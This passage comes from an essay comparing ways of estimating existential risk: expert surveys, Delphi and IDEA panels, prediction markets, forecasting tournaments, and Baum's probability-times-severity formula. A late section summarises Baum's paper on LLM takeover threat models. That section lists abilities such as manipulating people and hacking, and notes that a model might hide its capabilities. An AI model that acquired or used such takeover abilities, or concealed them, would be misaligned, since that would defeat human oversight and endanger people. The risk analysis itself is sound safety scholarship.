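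Alexey Turchin objects to medians for a different reason. If half the experts expect advanced AI before a certain date, then by their account a safety plan that is ready only on that date has roughly an even chance of being too late. Turchin therefore wants planners to focus on the earliest possible arrival and to define a "minimum acceptable level of AI risk". This makes sense for planning, but it does not give an estimate of when advanced AI is likely to arrive.

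Beard and colleagues rate surveys Medium for rigour because a survey can improve on a single opinion, and Low for uncertainty because organisers seldom take that opportunity. They also note that audiences respond at least as well to an overconfident poll of a few "experts" as to a large, careful survey, which gives organisers little reason to do better.

### Weighted aggregation

In Roger Cooke's "classical" approach, experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows or can easily find out. The estimates of those who do well then get more weight. In a simplified example, three experts with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 estimate a risk at 1, 5 and 30 per cent. The weighted mean is 5.1 per cent, while the simple mean is 12 per cent.

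Several studies have found Cooke's approach more accurate than simple averaging. Its rating for rigour is still slightly lower than that of ordinary surveys, because no calibration question can test a person's skill at predicting extinction. An organiser could test how well experts predict short-term AI milestones, but nobody knows how far that skill carries over to long-term predictions.

Other ways of weighting experts also have problems. Ratings by colleagues are often uninformative. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts on sea-level rise the same question two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. An organiser could give more weight to experts whose answers stay the same, but an expert's answer may change because they have learned something.

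The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, measured forecasting skill directly by asking more than 2,000 people to predict world events. It identified "superforecasters" who did well on many kinds of question, even against domain experts and intelligence professionals. Their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than 12 months ahead.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event occurs, a forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49, so lower scores are better. Beard and colleagues reverse this when they write that the project gave more weight to people with the highest Brier scores.

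Brier scores are also nearly useless for rare events. If the true probability is 1 per cent and someone reports 0.1 per cent, their expected score worsens by only about 0.00008. A contributor to *Are there superforecasts for existential risk?* makes this point about nuclear war, calling the incentive to forecast it accurately "really weak". So an excellent score on elections and trade disputes does not show that a person can tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

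### Enhanced solicitation

Some of these techniques take little effort. For example, one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved forecasters' accuracy.

David Manheim's unpublished interviews with infectious-disease experts are an example of better questioning. When Manheim asked about a natural disease that kills a billion people, the experts tended to dismiss the idea. Manheim explained that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged the experts to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. They then discussed what properties such a disease would need. Most eventually gave usable estimates, which agreed reasonably well. One still thought the event impossible but now argued that public health measures would always stop it. None would let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations.

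The interviews drew out knowledge that a questionnaire would have missed. They could also have raised the estimates if interviewers challenged answers of "impossible" more than high figures. Interviewers should press equally hard on both, and it would be useful to record each expert's answer before and after the challenge.

The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, organises an exchange among experts:

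1. A facilitator asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons behind it.
2. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons.
3. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them.
4. Everyone may revise their estimate.
5. The facilitator repeats the exchange if needed, ideally until the answers converge.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The IDEA protocol instead lets experts argue with each other directly and does not aim for consensus:

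1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate alone.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and defend their reasons.
3. Estimate: each submits a final figure anonymously.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the final figures.

The results of both methods depend on which experts take part. Some refuse to change their estimates, and others change them only to fit in. Agreement after a Delphi is therefore weak evidence if the experts changed their numbers but not their reasons. Discussion can also drive people towards opposite extremes, especially if they identify with rival disciplines or political camps. Experts may still be very uncertain at the end, as Bamber and Aspinall found with sea-level rise, but Beard and colleagues see showing that uncertainty honestly as an advantage in a field with so many overconfident figures.

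Beard, Rowe and Fox rate enhanced solicitation above the other four methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty and utility, though its cost makes it less accessible. When they wrote, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk. They recommend Delphi or IDEA for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and more structured methods for AI, where simple surveys were the norm.

### Prediction markets

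In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract that pays £1 trades at 5 pence, the price suggests a probability of about 5 per cent. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can profit by buying, so the price combines what many people know.

Market prices are unreliable estimates of the probability of extinction. A contract that pays out when everyone is dead is worthless even to someone who considers extinction likely, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. A bet on survival can pay, but only after a long wait. At 3 per cent interest, a guaranteed £1 in 75 years is worth about 11 pence today. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading access to survival shelters, which would be useful in some catastrophes.

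Beard and colleagues prefer markets on near misses, since traders would be alive to collect their winnings. Traders could bet on whether a large asteroid will pass within the Moon's orbit, or whether a non-state group will detonate a nuclear weapon. Someone would still have to estimate the chance that such an event leads to extinction. Long-range prices also tend to be biased, and traders who assume that the market knows better may not correct a wrong price. The paper therefore rates the method only Medium for rigour, despite its good record on other questions.

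The paper's example of a market on extinction is Metaculus, a website where users forecast whether humanity will die out by 2100. In July 2019 their median forecast was 1 per cent and their mean was 8 per cent. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe Metaculus as a community for group forecasting that borrows ideas from markets and tournaments. Users submit probabilities and earn points and reputation, and the site combines their forecasts. This is closer to weighted aggregation than to an ordinary market, so the Metaculus figures do not show that a market can price extinction.

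### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a large test of structured discussion that ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated long-term risks and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They discussed their reasons in teams, and the organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, so that the organisers could test whether these predictions give an early sign of long-range accuracy.

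The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, which differ by a factor of about eight. Later authors sometimes cite the experts' 3 per cent as the view of the tournament's "forecasters", which hides the main disagreement, between experts and superforecasters.

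Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format, recalling written exchanges with hasty notes and replies that took more than a week. One commenter cited drop-out rates of 51 per cent among experts and 19 per cent among superforecasters. The tournament therefore reflects badly on this style of debate, but it does not rule out better results from live discussion in small groups.

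The announcement's comments also mention a related survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. That is the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but until someone tests it, it would be wise to ask for small probabilities as both odds and percentages.

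By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall and that both beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. These results give no clear reason to favour either group's extinction estimate. Underestimating progress weakens any low estimate that relied on progress being slow, but correctly predicting how fast AI improves doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether it will kill everyone.

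The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a smaller follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, so an average of the two would represent neither group's view.

### Current expert panels on AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a full Delphi study on AI risks, run between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They then saw the other experts' anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own.

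The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable damage to society, so a costly series of cyberattacks might qualify without threatening civilisation. The study therefore followed the recommendation on method but did not estimate existential risk. Tournament forecasts for 2030 are far lower, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, partly because their threshold is about 800 million deaths.

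Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried and that their experts have no proven record as forecasters. The experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme harm, and they still disagreed after three rounds.

Another project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public repeatedly over three years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

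| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who wants a single figure must also estimate how likely each kind of progress is, and multiplying medians would bring back the problem of the three experts. The questions also need careful wording. An earlier LEAP question asked people to predict other people's judgements rather than simply what would happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on that question after readers objected.

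## Choosing a method: the authors' comparison, Baum's reply and the response

Beard and colleagues find no "standout winners" among the ten methods and rate each one Low or Very Low on at least one criterion. Bayesian networks, adapted large models and enhanced solicitation do best overall, but all three are hard to use. Beard and colleagues therefore advise researchers to pick a method that suits their resources and purpose, even if another has better ratings.

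At present, the choice seems to depend mostly on the hazard, with volcano researchers counting eruptions, for example, and AI researchers running surveys. Some of this is unavoidable, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to count, but Beard and colleagues think most of the methods could be useful far more widely. A government choosing between two laboratory safeguards, for example, needs a fault tree or a Bayesian network, because a survey estimate of pandemic risk would not show which safeguard helps more. Two researchers who only want to know whether a neglected hazard deserves a bigger project could start with a toy model. Beard and colleagues expect toy models to become less appealing as the field matures, but still value them for prompting research and supplying priors.

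### What a small team should use

Beard and colleagues write that toy models and opinion surveys perform best among the more accessible methods. Their ratings only partly support this. They rate three methods High for accessibility: analytical arguments, toy models and individual opinion. Toy models beat analytical arguments on every other criterion. They score higher than individual opinion on handling uncertainty but slightly lower on rigour.

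The case for surveys is weaker. Fault trees have the same ratings as surveys for rigour, uncertainty and accessibility, and are rated one point higher for utility. Prediction markets match surveys on all four. The difference in utility is small, and Beard and colleagues are less certain of the fault trees' rating, so it doesn't prove that fault trees are better. But the ratings give a small team no reason to prefer a survey. A survey may still be the right choice if the team doesn't understand a system well enough to draw a tree but can reach people who do.

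Beard and colleagues' advice on the harder methods is similarly odd, because they recommend enhanced solicitation more strongly than Bayesian networks, which equal or beat it on every criterion. This may be partly because researchers had already tried enhanced solicitation on pandemics and nuclear war, while nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk. The two also work well together, because a network needs many probabilities and experts often have to supply them.

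### One panel for everything?

To avoid choosing one method, Tonn and Stiefel had proposed that researchers apply them all and give the results to a panel of experts, who would study them before estimating the overall risk. Beard and colleagues reject this and would rather "let a thousand flowers bloom". They fear that a panel would blend very different perspectives into one, losing insight and adding bias, and that the extra work would discourage researchers.

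The objection about cost is convincing, since few groups could afford ten studies and a panel. The worry about blending is less convincing, because a panel could publish the separate results next to its own estimate. Without a panel, a policymaker with less expertise has to reconcile them. Beard and colleagues also praise enhanced solicitation for helping experts combine a broad range of knowledge into a coherent judgement. A Delphi study whose participants first read all the earlier estimates would come close to what Tonn and Stiefel proposed.

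### Why poor estimates survive

The paper's sharpest criticism is of how researchers present and cite estimates. Beard and colleagues think that researchers leave out their reasoning and uncertainty mainly to protect their reputations. An author who admits uncertainty looks less credible, and one who explains an estimate makes it easier for others to find a mistake. Researchers also keep repeating poor or even discredited figures when better ones exist, both in academic papers and in public.

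This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Habit, lack of time and ignorance of better sources could have the same effect. The remedy is sensible even if the explanation is wrong. Beard and colleagues accept that authors may need to simplify for the public, but want them to give other researchers a clear account of method and uncertainty. They think work on pandemics and space weather generally does this better, as do Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's analyses of nuclear war.

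Beard, Rowe and Fox's main model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports describe probability and confidence separately. "Likely" expresses a probability, while confidence is the report writers' judgement of how valid a finding is, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Suppose two hazards each have an estimated probability of 1 per cent this century, one based on decades of telescope observations and the other on a show of hands at a workshop. A reader who sees only the percentages would treat them alike, but new evidence is much more likely to change the second.

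One drawback of this system is that many estimates of existential hazards would get the same label, "low confidence", because evidence is scarce and experts disagree about most of these hazards. Authors would also need to name each estimate's weak point, such as a short record, a disputed model or a small group of respondents.

### Baum's reply: probability and severity

Baum is the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, and co-created the fault tree for superintelligence. Baum's reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, appeared in *Futures* in 2020. It builds on the evaluation more than it criticizes it, and adds three points, about severity, effort and decisions.

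Beard, Rowe and Fox had left severity aside. Baum argues that anyone who estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from a particular event has to consider it, because the event may happen without destroying civilisation:

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P2 is the probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. Baum follows Beard and colleagues in setting this threshold at the collapse of civilisation. To find P2, an analyst estimates the probability of each level of severity and adds up the probabilities for levels at or above the threshold.

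Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 20 per cent, and an analyst expects the following if one happens:

| Share of humanity killed | Probability, given a war |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 80% |
| 10% to 50% | 15% |
| 50% to 90% | 4% |
| More than 90% | 1% |

If civilisation collapses once half of humanity is dead, P2 is 4 + 1 = 5 per cent. The probability of an existential catastrophe is then 20 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent.

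The two factors need different kinds of research. Historical near misses and studies of warning systems can inform estimates of P1. P2 depends on what happens to the survivors, including whether they can grow food and keep some form of government. Researchers with good evidence about P1 can therefore overlook how little they know about P2. Asteroids are arguably the best understood of these hazards, but according to GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis*, a 2018 paper by Baum found that the human consequences of large impacts are poorly understood.

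The formula also helps to compare published figures. If one analyst counts only large nuclear wars and another counts any use of a nuclear weapon, the second should have a higher P1 and a lower P2. If the second analyst's P1 is 40 per cent and P2 is 2.5 per cent, the product is still 1 per cent. Pamlin and Armstrong's two figures for nuclear war differ by a factor of a thousand, which implies a P2 of only 0.1 per cent. Quoting the higher figure as the probability of extinction leaves out P2.

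### Where the threshold lies

Michael Aird, who built the database of existential-risk estimates, welcomed the formula but added that the threshold is uncertain too. Nobody knows, for example, whether civilisation could recover if every state collapsed and 99 per cent of people died. Aird suggested giving the threshold a probability distribution instead of a single value.

In the example above, a threshold of 10 per cent killed would make P2 20 per cent, and a threshold of 90 per cent would make it 1 per cent. Suppose the analyst gives these two thresholds a probability of 25 per cent each and the original threshold of 50 per cent the remaining half. The calculation is:

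P2 = (0.25 × 20%) + (0.5 × 5%) + (0.25 × 1%) = 7.75%

The risk over the century rises from 1 per cent to 1.55 per cent because the lower threshold adds 15 points to P2 while the higher one removes only 4. An analyst who uses only a best guess for the threshold would miss this increase. Aird notes that one could build the same uncertainty into P2 without a second distribution, and is more confident that the distinction helps people think than that it improves the final figure. Even so, readers can use the distinction to see whether two analysts disagree about the war or about how much damage civilisation can survive.

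Baum also discusses two complications, that catastrophes unfold at different speeds and that several can happen at once. A slow catastrophe may have no clear initial event. Climate change, for example, has already begun, so if the initial event is "some warming", P1 is 1 and P2 has to cover everything that follows. People also have decades to cut emissions or adapt, so the severity of climate change depends partly on future decisions.

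Adding up separate risks can give the wrong total when catastrophes happen simultaneously. Suppose a volcanic eruption would cut world food production by 30 per cent, a crop disease would cut it by 40 per cent, and civilisation would collapse if it lost half its food. Neither event passes the threshold alone, so each has a P2 of zero and the sum is zero. But if each independently has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given decade, there is a 1 per cent chance that both do, and if their effects overlap, civilisation collapses. The risk is higher still if one disaster makes the other more likely. Baum's *Academic Publications* lists an earlier paper about such a case, *Double Catastrophe* (2013). In it, people cool the planet by adding particles to the upper atmosphere, but a separate disaster disrupts the programme, and the warming it was holding back can return.

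In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their response to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) concentrate on definitions. They point out that a term like "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as descriptive, so using it can involve judging what is good or bad. This matters for the formula because the threshold depends on the definition. For example, a billion people might survive a war and live as farmers for thousands of years, without modern science or medicine. Researchers could in principle agree on how likely this is and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. More data would not settle that question, so an estimate should state which outcomes it counts.

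### Does quality always cost more?

Baum's second point is that easier methods generally produce worse results, so better analysis usually takes a larger investment. The paper's ratings allow a rough test. Count Very Low as 0, Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, with half points for ratings in between. Adding the points for rigour, uncertainty and utility gives each method a score out of 9:

| Accessibility | Scores on the other three criteria |
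|---|---|
| High | Analytical arguments 0, individual opinion 2.5, toy models 3 |
| Medium | Opinion surveys 4, prediction markets 4, fault trees 5 |
| Low | Weighted aggregation 3.5, enhanced solicitation 6.5, Bayesian networks 7.5 |
| Very Low | Adapted large models 9 |

Methods that are harder to use strongly tend to score better, and weighted aggregation is the one clear exception. It is harder to use than a survey but scores slightly worse, because the extra effort goes into testing how well experts make estimates, which nobody can test for extinction.

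The test is not independent evidence for Baum's claim, because the same people assigned all the ratings. If they expected difficult methods to be better, that could have shaped the scores. Researchers also tend to abandon methods that are both difficult and bad, which is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern.

Beard and colleagues accept the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but reply that the field could easily improve on both. These positions are compatible because the trade-off applies to people who already use their method well, and many do not. They had suggested in the original paper that setting out one's reasoning might even make it easier to reach a final judgement. For a small team, using an easy method properly is often a more realistic improvement than switching to a harder one.

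### When a decision needs a probability

Baum's third point is that risk management only sometimes requires a probability, and that analysts should aim to support real decisions. For example, suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would halve the chance of an accident that would cost £20 billion. If p is the probability of the accident without the safeguard, the expected saving is p times £10 billion, which exceeds the cost whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. If all credible estimates of p lie between 0.5 and 10 per cent, the safeguard is worth buying whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, a better estimate could change the decision.

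The same reasoning applies to research. GCRI's website describes a 2017 paper by Barrett that assesses the value of studying a global catastrophic risk before deciding what to do about it. Such assessments normally measure the benefits of new information in money or similar units. Because the stakes are so large, Barrett uses cost-effectiveness instead, which avoids putting a price on civilisation.

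Beard and colleagues respond that the purpose of an estimate affects which kinds of probability claim are appropriate. This fits Rowe and Beard's earlier distinction between prediction, setting priorities and coordination. It also leaves little disagreement with Baum, who wrote when announcing the reply that "many decisions could depend on how the risks are quantified". They still differ, mostly in emphasis. Beard, Rowe and Fox start from the need to compare hazards, which is hard to do without probabilities, while Baum starts from particular decisions, some of which don't require them.

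GCRI takes a middle position between people who want to quantify everything and people who object to quantifying anything so uncertain. It will quantify a risk only if there is "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so". This rule is reasonable, but it needs a standard for what counts as sufficient, and two careful analysts could easily set different ones.

### Baum's later practice on AI

A later paper gives some idea of when Baum thinks a risk should be quantified. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum 2024, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025) examines whether AI systems that produce text could seize control of the world with catastrophic results. The 2017 fault tree gave illustrative numbers for a similar danger, but here Baum uses what the paper calls a "lightly structured" model and gives no number.

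The model starts with six abilities that an AI might need for a takeover: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. A seventh characteristic is having dangerous goals. The formula again has two parts:

R = PT × PK

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, PT is the probability that the AI can take over, and PK is the probability that it does so with catastrophic results, given that it can. PT is not simply the product of six probabilities, because the abilities support one another. For example, an AI that can manipulate people may trick someone into revealing a password, which makes hacking easier. Baum says the theory of AI takeover is too uncertain to specify the full relationship.

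Baum then compared each ability with published evidence on the language models of the time. The models showed some sign of all six abilities but planned poorly, and people mostly used them as tools for hacking and research. Baum judged the probability that they could take over to be "low—perhaps very low". He did not put it at zero, because researchers might have missed some abilities, the list of necessary abilities might be wrong, and a model might be hiding what it can do. He recommended watching for the listed abilities and preparing stronger measures in case they appeared.

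That verdict is now out of date, because weakness at planning, hacking and AI research was a large part of Baum's case, and language models have since become much better at all three. But Baum assessed each ability separately, so a reader can see which parts of the argument need revision. That would be much harder if Baum had given only a figure, such as 0.1 per cent.

Leaving out the number also leaves "very low" open to interpretation: one reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Monitoring is cheap enough to make sense on either reading, which supports Baum's point that some decisions need no precise probability. But Baum also concluded that more aggressive measures might be unwarranted until warning signs emerged. That conclusion is harder to judge without a figure, because someone who reads "very low" as one in a hundred could reasonably disagree when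 everyone's life is at stake.

The paper is also relevant to the dispute about definitions. Baum counts a takeover as catastrophic if it causes a large decline in the world's "moral value", for example through extinction, much worse living conditions or great suffering. That definition is openly normative, as Beard and colleagues had said such terms can be.

### An objection to multiplying by the stakes

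Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a deeper objection in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that expected-value approaches are hard to justify when a decision involves this much uncertainty. An expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cremer and Kemp criticise the framework on which the study of existential risk was founded. The framework's supporters believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, and that people have an overwhelming duty to protect it, even through exceptional actions.

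When so much is at stake, tiny probabilities can dominate a decision. Suppose the future could contain 10 million billion lives. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives in expectation. If the true reduction is one in a trillion, the figure falls to 10,000. None of the ten methods can reliably distinguish between these reductions, so the calculation is little help in deciding how much to sacrifice for the policy.

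GCRI, by contrast, works within a tradition that commonly measures risk as probability times severity. The disagreement is therefore about how people should use the estimates as well as how good the estimates are. Cremer and Kemp's objection is strongest where a tiny, poorly known probability is multiplied by a huge number of future lives. It is much weaker in the example of the £10 million safeguard, where the harm is limited and every credible estimate leads to the same choice.
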